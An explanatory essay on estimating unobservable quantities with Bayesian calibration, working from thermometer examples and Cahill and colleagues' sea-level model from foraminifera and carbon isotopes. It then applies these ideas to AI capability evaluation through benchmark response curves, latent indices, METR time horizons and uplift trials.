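# Estimating AI capability from several imperfect evaluations with Bayesian calibration

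## What proxies, calibration and AI evaluations are

Bayesian calibration is a statistical method for estimating a quantity that nobody can observe directly, using observable quantities that vary with it. Earth scientists use it to estimate sea levels from centuries ago. AI researchers have a similar problem because they have to judge what a model can do from tests, which often disagree. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of tests. Yet in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including these two, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

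Both results can be correct. A test score is evidence about ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else affects the score.

### Two faulty thermometers

Suppose someone wants to know the air temperature in a garden and has two poor thermometers. The one on the porch reads too high because the house leaks heat. The one on the shed is right on average, but its readings fluctuate with the sun and wind. The air temperature is the *target*, the quantity we want to know but cannot observe directly. Each reading is a *proxy*, an observable quantity that varies with the target but also with other things, such as sun, wind or heat from the house.

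To find out how far to trust the two thermometers, the owner borrows an accurate one for forty mornings and writes down all three readings. This is *calibration*, learning the relation between proxy and target from cases where both are known. The forty mornings are the *training set* (different from the text a language model learns from). Over those mornings the air averaged 10°C, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average. The porch thermometer read 2 degrees too high on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The shed thermometer's errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees.

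These figures form a *forward model*, a statistical description of the readings a given temperature would produce. On a 16-degree morning, the porch thermometer should show about 18, give or take 2, and a month of such readings could be simulated with a random number generator. *On Bayesian Modelling of the Uncertainties in Palaeoclimate Reconstruction* (2012), a paper on inferring past climates from pollen, describes the forward model as a mechanism that generates data in the direction of causation, from climate to proxy.

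The owner wants to go the other way, from the reading to the temperature. The calibrated relation that does this is called a *transfer function*. For the porch thermometer, the simplest one is "subtract 2". *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Reconstructing Sea Levels* (Cahill, Kemp and colleagues, 2015) uses a much more complex one to estimate the height at which salt-marsh mud settled from counts of tiny shelled organisms in the mud.

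### Bayes' rule, with numbers

Subtracting 2 throws away everything the owner knew before looking at the porch. Bayes' rule keeps it:

P(T | r) = P(r | T) × P(T) / P(r)

Here T is the temperature, r is the reading, and the vertical bar means "given". P(T) is the *prior*, the probability distribution for the temperature before the reading. P(r | T) comes from the forward model. P(T | r) is the *posterior*, the distribution after the reading. The denominator, P(r), is the same for every temperature and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

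Suppose the accurate thermometer has gone back to its owner, and the porch thermometer reads 18 degrees the next morning. We use the spread of temperatures over the forty mornings as the prior, a bell curve centred on 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. Under that prior, 10 degrees is about three times as plausible as 16. But a reading of 18 is about 90 times as probable at 16 degrees as at 10, because it is exactly what the forward model predicts at 16, whereas at 10 it is 6 degrees, or three of the forward model's standard deviations, above the expected 12. Combining the two ratios makes 16 degrees about 29 times as plausible as 10.

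Doing this for every possible temperature gives the whole posterior. With bell curves, a shortcut is to weight each piece of information by one over its squared standard deviation. The prior gets a weight of 1/16 and the porch reading 1/4, so the reading counts four times as much. The posterior is centred on (10 + 4 × 16) / 5 = 14.8 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. A 90% *credible interval*, a range that contains the unknown with 90% posterior probability, runs from 11.9 to 17.7.

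The owner adds the shed thermometer in the same way. Its weight is 1/16, the same as the prior's, so if it shows 12, the centre moves to (10 + 4 × 16 + 12) / 6 = 14.3, with an interval from 11.6 to 17.0. The interval got narrower even though the porch thermometer showed 16 and the shed thermometer 12. It would have been just as wide had they agreed, because in this simple model the width depends only on the scatter the owner assumed beforehand. The calculation also requires the two thermometers to err independently, which they probably wouldn't if both hung on the same sunny wall.

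Epoch AI has switched to Bayesian methods and can now estimate the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. It puts a 72% probability on GPT-6 Astra being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% on Astra being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A ranking alone would place Astra above both models without showing that the second comparison is much more certain.

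Such probabilities are only as accurate as the forward model. If the owner insulates the house, the porch thermometer may stop reading 2 degrees high. If the model still assumes that it does, the credible interval will be in the wrong place but no wider than before.

### Classical and inverse calibration

There are two ways to estimate a transfer function from a training set, and they give different answers. *Classical calibration* models the proxy given the target, then inverts the result. For the porch thermometer, the reading is the temperature plus 2, so a reading of 18 means 16 degrees. *Inverse calibration* regresses the target on the proxy, which here means fitting a line that predicts the temperature directly from the reading. In the forty mornings, that line has a slope of 0.8 rather than 1, because an unusually high reading is usually part warmth and part error. For a reading of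 18, it predicts 10 + 0.8 × (18 − 12) = 14.8 degrees.

This is the same as the earlier posterior mean because inverse calibration contains a prior. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (2015) derives inverse calibration from classical calibration by assuming that the unknown targets are independent draws from a single normal distribution, then applying Bayes' rule. The prior is that new cases look like the training set, so the estimates shrink towards the training-set average.

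With these figures, inverse calibration has a smaller average squared error than classical calibration when the true temperature is within 6 degrees of the training average, because the shrinkage reduces noise more than it distorts the estimate. Outside that range, its error is larger. On a 30-degree day, for example, the porch thermometer will show about 32, which classical calibration converts to 30 degrees and inverse calibration to 26. The tree-ring paper also concludes that, in general, inverse calibration has the smaller squared error only close to the training average.

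Cahill and colleagues note that inverse methods became popular because they take less computation, and that in published comparisons they often do as well as classical methods or better. Such results are expected when the test cases resemble the training set. But in *Discussion of: A statistical analysis of multiple temperature proxies* (2011), a statistician objected that historical climate reconstruction clearly extrapolates beyond the calibration period, and that the inverse approach gives up too much there for the sake of tractability.

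The objection also applies fairly strongly to AI, because people most want to assess the newest models, which tend to score higher than any model in the training set. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, entered Epoch's index at 174, when the previous record was 169. A method that pulls estimates towards the average of past models would underestimate the capability of such models.

A Bayesian model uses classical calibration almost by construction, because Bayes' rule requires P(r | T), the probability of the proxy given the target, which classical calibration supplies. Cahill and colleagues call Bayesian calibration "inherently classical". The posterior still shrinks towards the prior, as the estimate of 14.8 shows, but the prior is now explicit and the owner can change it. In July, the owner can switch to a summer prior without recalibrating any thermometer. With a very wide, flat prior, the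 estimate returns to 16.

### What AI evaluations record

There is no accurate measure of an AI model's capability to calibrate evaluations against. There are several kinds of evaluation, and the results of each depend on other things as well as capability.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them, and its score is usually the share a model gets right. The score also depends on the wording of the prompt, mistakes in the answer key and whether the model met similar questions during training. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that benchmarks often compare new AI models with older ones rather than with people, that they favour tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that developers may report only their flattering results, which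 is why Epoch also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that even an honestly reported average tells a reader little about why a model succeeds, where it fails or how its abilities carry over outside the test.

An *agent task suite* gives a model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a job that takes many steps. The score depends on the model, the software around it and the time it had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* therefore reports both the score and the time per task for OSWorld 2.0, a suite of computer-use tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A suite's average also depends on which jobs its builders include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and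 colleagues (2026) built 206 tasks with 14 specialised data partners. They chose fields such as chip design and quantitative trading because they expect advanced AI to matter most there, and they criticise rival suites for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Both choices are defensible, but they could produce different rankings of the same models.

Some suites also rely on human judgement. For the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work, according to Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, sorted the failed submissions of agents from 2025 and found that 45.6% fell short of professional quality, while 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing source files or empty folders.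 An empty folder and a mediocre design both count as failures, though they are quite different evidence about what the agent could have done.

A *human-uplift trial* measures how much access to an AI model changes its participants' performance on a particular task. Researchers give some participants access to the model and others no access, ideally at random, and compare how well the two groups do. The result depends on how skilled the participants already were and how well they used the model, so a very capable model can produce little uplift among experts who hardly needed help, or among beginners who asked it the wrong questions.

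*Expert judgement* is the least formal kind. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives the example of red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour and rate its risk subjectively. Experts can notice things no answer key covers, but their ratings depend on what they thought to try and how strict they are.

The best of these measures still can't be treated as capability itself. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that even on a single well-made test, a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. Estimating capability from scores therefore requires a forward model for the score.

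### The logistic response curve

The usual choice comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. The idea is that a score depends on the gap between the ability of whoever takes the test and the difficulty of the test. Far below the difficulty, scores stay near zero. Around it they climb, and well above it they flatten out near 100%, so that the whole relation looks like a stretched S. Epoch AI's *Methodology* writes it as a logistic function:

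expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability. D is the benchmark's *difficulty*, the capability at which a model should score 50% on average. The *slope*, α, governs how fast the expected score rises around that point. In exam research, the curve usually gives the probability of answering a single question correctly, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook calls it an item characteristic curve. Epoch AI applies the same shape to whole benchmarks. Its index combines 41 of them, according to its *Overview*.

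A benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply within a narrow range of capability. On Epoch's scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, the reasoning test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. As capability goes from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

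*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes this trade-off to the difficulty of the questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark is very sensitive near that difficulty and barely sensitive elsewhere. Spreading out the difficulties widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the result noisier.

Because the curve runs from capability to score, it is a forward model in the same sense as "temperature plus 2", and one can invert it:

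C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

where s is the score as a fraction and ln the natural logarithm. A score of 60% then points to a capability of about 147 on ARC-AGI and about 150 on WeirdML. The inversion also shows what happens near the ceiling. On ARC-AGI a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, and a rise from 97% to 99% to more than 5. A couple of mislabelled answers per hundred questions would hardly matter in the middle of the curve. Near the top they can swamp the difference between two models, and once every model under comparison scores up there, the benchmark has reached *saturation* and no longer separates them.

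## How the sea-level model combines two proxies

Fossil shells have a weakness much like that of a saturated benchmark. Two species of foraminifera, the tiny shelled organisms in the sea-level study, live all over the upper part of New Jersey's salt marshes, so finding them in old mud reveals little about the height at which the mud settled. Edwards (2015), one of the study's referees, pointed out in *Interactive comment on "A Bayesian hierarchical model for reconstructing relative sea level"* that these species also dominate its two mud cores. The published version, *A Bayesian hierarchical model for reconstructing relative sea level* (Cahill, Kemp and colleagues, 2016), therefore adds a second proxy, the carbon in the mud, which distinguishes the upper edge of the marsh from everything below it.

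The target is relative sea level, the height of the sea measured against the land at that spot. The model gets there through another unknown, the elevation of the marsh surface within the tides when the mud settled:

sea level then = height of the layer today − elevation at which it formed

If a layer lies 1.5 metres below today's mean tide level, and its fossils suggest that it formed 0.8 metres above the mean tide level of its own time, the sea was 2.3 metres lower when the layer formed than it is now. Surveyors can measure the layer's height today, but the elevation at which it formed has to come from the proxies, and any error in that elevation causes an equal error in the sea-level estimate.

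### From shell counts to elevation

Each species of foraminifera tolerates a different amount of flooding, and flooding depends mainly on elevation. To learn the relation between species and elevation, Cahill and colleagues used a training set of 172 samples of surface mud from 12 marshes in southern New Jersey. Earlier fieldwork had measured each sample's elevation and counted its shells, which numbered between 8 and 307 per sample and came from 18 species in all. Because tides are larger at some marshes than at others, the elevations are on a common scale, where 0 is the average level of the day's lower low tide and 100 is the average level of its higher high tide.

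The forward model runs from elevation to shells. At elevation e, a shell has probability p₁(e) of belonging to species 1, p₂(e) of belonging to species 2, and so on. Counting the shells in a sample is then like drawing balls from an urn, and the count follows a multinomial distribution:

P(y₁, …, y₁₈ | e) ∝ p₁(e)^y₁ × p₂(e)^y₂ × … × p₁₈(e)^y₁₈

Here y₁ is the number of shells of species 1, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

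Older methods use percentages, but raw counts also record the sample size, and a larger sample is stronger evidence. Suppose a marsh has only two species, A and B, and A makes up half the shells at a low elevation and 30% at a high one. A layer with 3 shells of A out of 10 is 2.3 times as probable at the high elevation as at the low one. With 30 out of 100, the same percentage, the ratio is about 3,700. Similarly, 80% on a thousand benchmark questions is much stronger evidence than 80% on ten. Real counts vary more than random sampling alone would produce, so the model has an extra error term, whose size can vary with elevation.

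The probabilities come from a response curve for each species. Species l gets a score λ_l(e) that varies smoothly with elevation, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_l(e) = exp(λ_l(e)) / Σ_k exp(λ_k(e))

Each score curve is a penalised spline, a sum of overlapping bumps whose heights depend on the data. A prior keeps neighbouring heights close together, so the curve stays smooth unless the samples support a sharper change. The curve can be skewed or have two peaks.

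Cahill and colleagues wanted to improve on the weighted-averaging transfer function, a much simpler method. It gives each species an optimum, which is the average elevation of the samples that contain it, weighted by abundance. The estimate for a fossil layer is the average of the optima of the species in it. This implies a symmetrical bell curve for every species, but only two of the eight most common species in New Jersey have one. *Miliammina fusca*, a low-marsh species, peaks at 31 on its Bayesian response curve, but its weighted-average optimum is 78, probably because the cluster of training samples around 90 pulls the average up.

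Flexible curves are also easier to distort. The curve for *Miliammina fusca* rises again slightly above 120, where the species shouldn't live, because of three odd samples. Edwards suspected that the tide had washed the shells in, and noted that such outliers affect a fixed bell curve less. Cahill (2016) agreed in a reply under the same title, but kept the samples because the earlier study had kept them.

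To estimate the elevation of a fossil layer, the model starts from a flat prior between 0 and 150 and multiplies it by the probability of the layer's shell count at each elevation. It repeats this for many plausible sets of response curves, so uncertainty about the curves widens the estimate. The other referee worried that earlier Bayesian transfer functions used very informative priors, which can make a method look better in tests than it is. Cahill (2016) responded in a separate reply that the flat prior addresses this concern.

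### The carbon-isotope term

The second proxy is δ¹³C, which measures how much carbon-13 the mud contains relative to ordinary carbon-12, in parts per thousand above or below a standard. The carbon comes mostly from plants that grew on the spot. The grasses that cover the marsh below the 100 mark use C4 photosynthesis. The reeds and shrubs that dominate above it use C3 photosynthesis and contain less carbon-13. In New Jersey, δ¹³C is between −28 and −22 in mud from above the 100 mark and between −18.9 and −12 in mud from below it. Values between these ranges don't indicate which side of the mark the mud formed on.

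The isotopes enter the calculation as one more factor:

P(e | y, z) ∝ P(y | e) × P(z | e) × P(e)

Here z is the measured δ¹³C. P(z | e) is a bell curve around a typical value, which depends on whether e is above or below 100. The typical values are themselves unknown, and their priors are flat over the two ranges just given. (The printed formula pairs the ranges with the wrong sides of the line, apparently by a slip, since the text around it has them the right way round.)

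A bell curve has tails, so no δ¹³C reading completely rules out an elevation above or below 100. Suppose that, based on the shells alone, the probability of an elevation above 100 is 40%, and that the measured δ¹³C is 20 times as probable below 100 as above it. The odds of an elevation above 100 then fall from 2:3 to 2:60, and its probability falls to about 3%. If the layer had been full of shells that hardly ever occur below 100, an elevation above 100 might have remained more probable despite the same reading.

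The isotope thresholds set the ranges for the typical values, but they are not hard limits on elevation. Intermediate readings have their own typical value, which is chosen by the reading rather than the elevation, so this part of the model is not strictly a forward model.

Multiplying the shell and isotope terms is valid only if, once we know the elevation, the shells give no further information about the isotopes. Sweeney, Salter-Townshend and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Challenges in Estimating Past Climate Changes*, use this condition, called conditional independence, as the general basis for combining proxies. This condition holds only if the model includes every important environmental variable. They think the sea-level model works well because both of its proxies provide information about a single variable.

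Salinity could still bias the estimate, because it affects the foraminifera and fresher water also suits C3 plants. An unusually fresh marsh might therefore look higher than it was on both proxies. This would be a *shared error*, which pushes several proxies in the same direction and so remains after averaging. When the other referee asked about including salinity, Cahill replied that nobody had collected the data for this case study.

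### The full posterior and its three modules

A history of sea level also needs dates. The full model therefore estimates the sea level s, the formation elevation e and the age t of every layer, along with four sets of parameters: θ for the response curves, α for the isotopes, ψ for the build-up of mud and φ for the way sea level changes. The posterior is a product of factors:

p(s, e, t, θ, α, ψ, φ | data) ∝ p(y | e, θ) × p(z | e, α) × p(y′ | e′, θ) × p(r | t, ψ, d) × p(t | d, ψ) × p(s | e, d, t, φ, ω) × p(θ) × p(α) × p(ψ) × p(φ)

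- p(y | e, θ) is the probability of the fossil shell counts, given the elevations and the response curves.
- p(z | e, α) is the probability of the isotope readings, given the elevations.
- p(y′ | e′, θ) is the probability of the modern shell counts at their surveyed elevations. This factor gives the response curves their shape.
- p(r | t, ψ, d) is the probability of the radiocarbon dates r, given the true ages of the layers and their depths d.
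- p(t | d, ψ) describes how mud accumulates, and makes deeper layers older.
- p(s | e, d, t, φ, ω) turns elevations into sea levels by the subtraction above, using fixed survey values ω, and describes how sea level varies over time.
- p(θ), p(α), p(ψ) and p(φ) are the priors.

Fitting the whole model at once would take an enormous amount of computation, so Cahill and colleagues split it into three modules, following earlier work on past climates.

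The calibration module uses only the modern samples, and produces a posterior for the response curves:

p(θ | y′, e′) ∝ p(y′ | e′, θ) × p(θ)

The dating module, an existing program called Bchron, estimates an age for every centimetre of mud from a limited number of dates per core. The average uncertainty is about 30 years in the Cape May Courthouse core and about 50 years in the Leeds Point core. Bchron passes the mean and standard deviation of each layer's age to the rest of the model.

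The process module combines the response curves and ages with the fossil shells and isotopes to estimate a sea level for each layer. It then fits a continuous history through these points, allowing for error in both the ages and the heights. The prior applies to the rate of change, and the model adds up the rates over time to get sea level. Cahill and colleagues can therefore estimate the rate for any year, with an interval.

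The calibration module passes on a whole distribution of response curves, whereas the older method, weighted averaging, passes on a single fixed set of optima. In the Cape May Courthouse core, the Bayesian function with shells alone gave a two-sigma uncertainty (two standard deviations either side of the estimate) of 15.1 to 45.7 units, depending on the layer. Weighted averaging gave between 28.0 and 29.0 units for every layer, whatever shells it contained, because one overall error figure from the training set outweighed everything specific to the layer.

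However, the model never uses the fossils to revise the response curves. This assumes that fossils would add almost nothing to the calibration, an assumption Sweeney and colleagues regard as small and conservative. Keeping the curves fixed also lets researchers analyse a new site without refitting them, and it stops an unusual layer from distorting them. But if the curves no longer suit the fossils, the model can't correct them. The equivalent for AI would be to calibrate benchmarks on older AI models and leave the curves fixed when a new one arrives.

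### What "fully quantified" leaves out

In the abstract of their 2015 preprint, Cahill and colleagues promised "fully quantified uncertainty". Edwards objected that the model left out many sources of error, including mud compaction, changes in tidal range, land movement, shell decay, and possible changes in how a species responds to elevation. Cahill agreed, and the published abstract uses the phrase "quantified uncertainty" instead.

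Passing distributions from step to step accounts only for errors that the model includes. The response curves are estimated from 172 modern mud samples alone. Their uncertainty reflects how well those samples determine the curves, but not the possibility that a species preferred a different elevation a thousand years ago. Other proxies have shifted in this way. For example, the growth of some northern trees stopped following temperature in the late twentieth century. Cahill and colleagues excluded fossil layers whose mix of species was too unlike any modern sample, but that check cannot detect a familiar mix that used to occur at a different elevation.

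The normal approximations also lose information. Bchron's simulations always keep the layers in order of age, but once each age becomes a separate bell curve, the ages of neighbouring layers can overlap. Cahill and colleagues found that this had minimal effect on the estimated sea levels, because the process module updates the ages again. They also use a normal approximation for the combined distribution of age and sea level. If a response curve had two peaks, the shells could support two quite different elevations, and the approximation would merge them into one broad hump centred on an elevation that neither the shells nor the isotopes supported.

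The isotope ranges come from local knowledge, mainly surface samples at three New Jersey sites, so another coast would need its own ranges. The model also sets the boundary between the plant communities at exactly 100. Edwards noted that plant zones can vary considerably in elevation, which was one reason researchers turned to microfossils.

### Tests against surveyed mud and tide gauges

For the first test, Cahill and colleagues split the 172 modern samples at random into ten groups and predicted the elevations in each group from the other nine, a procedure called cross-validation. The two-sigma bounds contained the surveyed elevation for 90% of the samples with the Bayesian function, using shells alone, and for 92% with weighted averaging. The Bayesian bounds were a quarter narrower, averaging 21 units either side of the estimate compared with 28, but they missed three or four more samples.

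That looks like a good tradeoff, but both methods were somewhat overconfident, since two-sigma bounds should contain the truth about 95% of the time for a bell-shaped distribution. The test was also fairly easy, because with random groups, most samples are predicted from data that include neighbours from their own marsh. Leaving out a whole marsh at a time would have been harder.

The errors of weighted averaging also showed the shrinkage of inverse calibration. It placed samples between about 10 and 70 too high, by 16.6 units on average, and samples between about 120 and 140 too low, by 22.5. The Bayesian function did not show this pattern, although weighted averaging did better between 80 and 100.

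Tide gauges provided a test on data from outside the training set. Four gauges in the region recorded a rise of about 30 centimetres between 1911 and 2012. Compared with their average, the reconstruction from shells and isotopes had a mean squared error of 0.003 square metres, or a typical error of 5 to 6 centimetres. The two single-proxy methods, weighted averaging and the Bayesian function with shells alone, each had a mean squared error of 0.014 square metres, or a typical error of about 12 centimetres. More flexible response curves alone did not improve accuracy in this test, and the improvement came from adding the second proxy, as Edwards had already observed of the preprint.

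This test uses only the core from Cape May Courthouse, though, because the Leeds Point record ends around 1750 and doesn't overlap with the gauges. All of the core's isotope readings fell in the C4 range, so the second proxy added the same constraint to every layer, that it formed below the 100 line. Adding this proxy lowered the core's average estimated elevation from 96.2 to 87.5. The result shows that this correction worked at this site, but not that using two proxies generally halves the error.

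Adding the second proxy also moved an estimate outside its original 95% interval. With shells alone, the Bayesian model put the rate of sea-level rise in 2000 at 4.1 millimetres a year, with a 95% interval from 3.27 to 4.92. With the isotopes added, the estimate fell to 3.16.

The figure usually quoted for precision is a 28% average reduction in uncertainty, but the published paper gives two different baselines for it. The abstract compares the model with weighted averaging. The results section compares it with the Bayesian function using shells alone, and the reductions are 32% at Cape May Courthouse and about 25% at Leeds Point, which average roughly 28%. The conclusions also attribute the 28% to adding the second proxy. The shells-only baseline is therefore the better reading, and the abstract's wording is probably a mistake.

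The reduction in uncertainty varied widely around that average. At Leeds Point, it averaged about 50% and reached 70% in layers that the isotopes placed above the line, because the plausible range shrank from 0–150 to 100–150. A coarse proxy can therefore be very informative if it happens to rule out most of the plausible range.

### Scatter that more calibration data cannot remove

Collecting more surface mud would improve the response curves, but it would narrow the elevation estimates much less. In the porch thermometer example, readings scatter by 2 degrees around their average offset, and forty mornings are enough to estimate that offset to within about 2/√40, or 0.3 degrees. With a flat prior, a new temperature estimate then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.3²), or 2.02 degrees, and four thousand mornings would reduce it only to 2.00.

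For any straight-line calibration with enough cases, the 95% interval is roughly

estimate ± 2σ / |b|

where σ is the scatter of the proxy around the line and b is the slope of the line. The number of calibration cases does not appear. More cases give a better estimate of σ, but they don't make it smaller. Whatever variance the calibration leaves unexplained must therefore appear in the reconstruction. Someone who reported only the uncertainty of the fitted line would give the garden temperature to within 0.6 degrees, when the honest figure is about 4.

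The uncertainty in a capability estimate depends as much on the slope of the benchmark's curve as on the scatter of scores around it. Near a score of 50%, a logistic curve with slope parameter α rises by α/4 per point of capability. If models' scores scattered around their curves by 5 percentage points, the standard deviation in capability would be about 1 point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 on WeirdML. Calibrating on more older models would not reduce this uncertainty.

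Repeated measurements help only if the error varies randomly from one measurement to the next. If the error comes from something that persists, such as heat leaking from the house, ten readings in a row will all share it. To reduce that error, the owner would have to measure its cause and include that in the model.

### Proxies with more than one cause

Bowen, Fischer-Femal and colleagues (2020) do this for the deep ocean in *Joint inversion of proxy system models to reconstruct paleoenvironmental time series*, using two chemical measurements on the shells of foraminifera from the sea floor. The ratio of magnesium to calcium rises by about 0.1 units for each degree of warming. The oxygen-isotope value falls by about 0.24 units per degree, but it also depends on the oxygen isotopes in the seawater, which change as ice sheets grow and shrink.

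If the oxygen value in one layer is 0.5 units higher than in the next, the water may have been 2 degrees colder, or there may have been more ice on land. Neither proxy alone is enough to tell which. If the magnesium ratio is also 0.2 lower, colder water explains both readings. If the ratio is unchanged, more ice is the better explanation.

Researchers commonly combine the two proxies in steps, estimating the temperature from magnesium and then using it in the oxygen equation. Bowen and colleagues put both forward models into one Bayesian model and estimate all the unknowns together, a method they call Joint Proxy Inversion. The two proxies then don't have to come from the same layers, and the uncertainty in each carries over to the other.

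The fossil data also help to set the calibration parameters, unlike in the sea-level model. In an 18-million-year record from the Pacific, most of these parameters stayed close to their estimates from the calibration data. But fitting the oxygen readings from the last 800,000 years required a much larger scatter than the calibration data implied. A one-way fit would have kept the smaller scatter and produced intervals that were too narrow.

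Joint estimation also accounts for correlated errors. If Bowen and colleagues had treated their estimates as independent, they would have concluded that deep-water temperatures diverged from today's about a million years earlier than the joint analysis supports. When they compared seawater at two other sites, assuming independence instead understated the evidence for a difference, because errors in the shared calibration largely cancel in the difference between the two estimates.

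Joint inversion cannot separate two causes if the data don't distinguish between them. At a site off the Iberian coast, the oxygen record was much denser than the magnesium record, and Bowen and colleagues could not determine whether its rapid swings came from the seawater or from undetected changes in temperature. AI evaluations can have the same problem with *elicitation*, the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. If every evaluation of a new model uses the same setup, a joint analysis cannot separate the model's contribution to the score from the setup's. Running even a few of the tests with a different setup would provide some evidence for separating them.

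## Choosing the capability to estimate and the evidence that anchors it

Surveyors had measured the elevation of all 172 samples of modern mud used in the sea-level calibration, so Cahill and colleagues could see which shells occur at which height. In AI evaluation, benchmark scores correspond to the shell counts, but no AI model comes with a known capability that would correspond to the measured elevations.

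Evaluators therefore have to define the target capability and find an *anchor* for it. An anchor is a case, task or outside measurement whose relation to the target they treat as known, and they use it to fix the scale. There are four main kinds of target.

| Target | What anchors it | What it costs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent index | Two reference models, whose values are a convention | Very little, because the scores already exist | Which models are stronger overall, and how fast are they improving? |
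| Human working time | The hours people need for the same tasks | Wages for long tasks, once per task | How big a job can a model finish? |
| Effect on real work | Finished work, or the time people took over it | New participants or judges for every model | What does the model change in practice? |
| Capability level | A written threshold | Expert time and access to the model | Is some action due now? |

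### A latent index

A latent index gives each model the single number that best accounts for its scores on many benchmarks, so the benchmarks determine which capability it estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 benchmarks to estimate the capabilities of about 200 models, and Epoch's public index uses the same approach.

The main argument for an index is its coverage. One early version from Epoch AI used 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The fitted curves let the index compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The index can also compare models across years, which a single benchmark rarely can, because most saturate within one to three years. For example, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 92% on a set of school maths problems and 1% on a mock competition exam. GPT-5,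 from 2025, scored 87% on that exam and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. The exam links the easy test to the hard one because both models have scores on it, and results from dozens of other models and benchmarks strengthen the link.

An index could also give early warning of faster progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

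The order in which an index ranks models is fairly robust, but the distances between them depend on the curve that turns scores into capability. Suppose three models score 20%, 50% and 90% on a benchmark. With the logistic curve, the capability gap between the second and third models is 1.6 times the gap between the first and second. With an asymmetric curve, s = 1 − e^(−e^x), which approaches 100% more abruptly than it leaves zero, the two gaps are nearly equal. With the mirror image of that curve, the second gap is 2.2 times the first. All three curves rank the models in the same order, but they would support different claims about whether progress had sped up. Fixing two models at 130 and 150 sets the zero and the size of the unit, but it doesn't ensure that a one-point gap represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale.

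A further objection is that people build benchmarks in response to the models they measure. When Kan and colleagues released GDPx in early November 2026, the best model scored only 12%. They consider this headroom a strength because it lets the benchmark distinguish between future models. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%. Headroom makes a benchmark last longer, but if every builder aims just above the current models, the tests change along with the capability they are supposed to measure. If progress slows while builders pack their questions into an ever narrower range of difficulty, small gains in capability will still produce large jumps in score. The fit can attribute those jumps to the benchmarks only by assuming that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness.

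Defenders of an index can reply that it doesn't need natural units if it predicts an external outcome, such as the share of freelance projects that a client would accept. They can fit a second curve from the index to that outcome. If someone then stretches the top half of the index, the second curve can be rescaled to match, and the predicted outcomes stay the same.

I think this reply works in principle, but it requires outcomes for many models across the whole range of the index. Between widely spaced anchors, and above the highest one, we still have to assume the shape of the second curve, and the choice of units matters again.

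### Hours, effects and levels

Human working time is a measure that people outside AI research already understand. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR scores a task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it, and uses these times to estimate the length of task a model can complete. The times are expensive to collect. Three people each spending 80 hours on a task at $150 an hour cost $36,000, but their times can be reused for every later model.

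This anchor becomes weaker as tasks get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their update of METR's measure adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. Hours also measure how hard a task is for people, which can differ from how hard it is for a model. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, although the same models do well at coding. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph* and argues that the benchmark's design isn't good enough for its role as a bellwether of AI progress.

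A measured effect on real work is closer to what an employer or a regulator wants to know, but it depends on which work one counts. A May 2026 note by METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, which can differ considerably when people change what they work on. For example, an analyst who used to make one chart a day might make ten with AI, but the gain in value depends on how useful the extra charts are.

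Trials of this kind must be paid for again with each new model. The LessWrong essay *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 per model for 50 tasks of about an hour each, and perhaps ten times as much with experts. Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt this figure.

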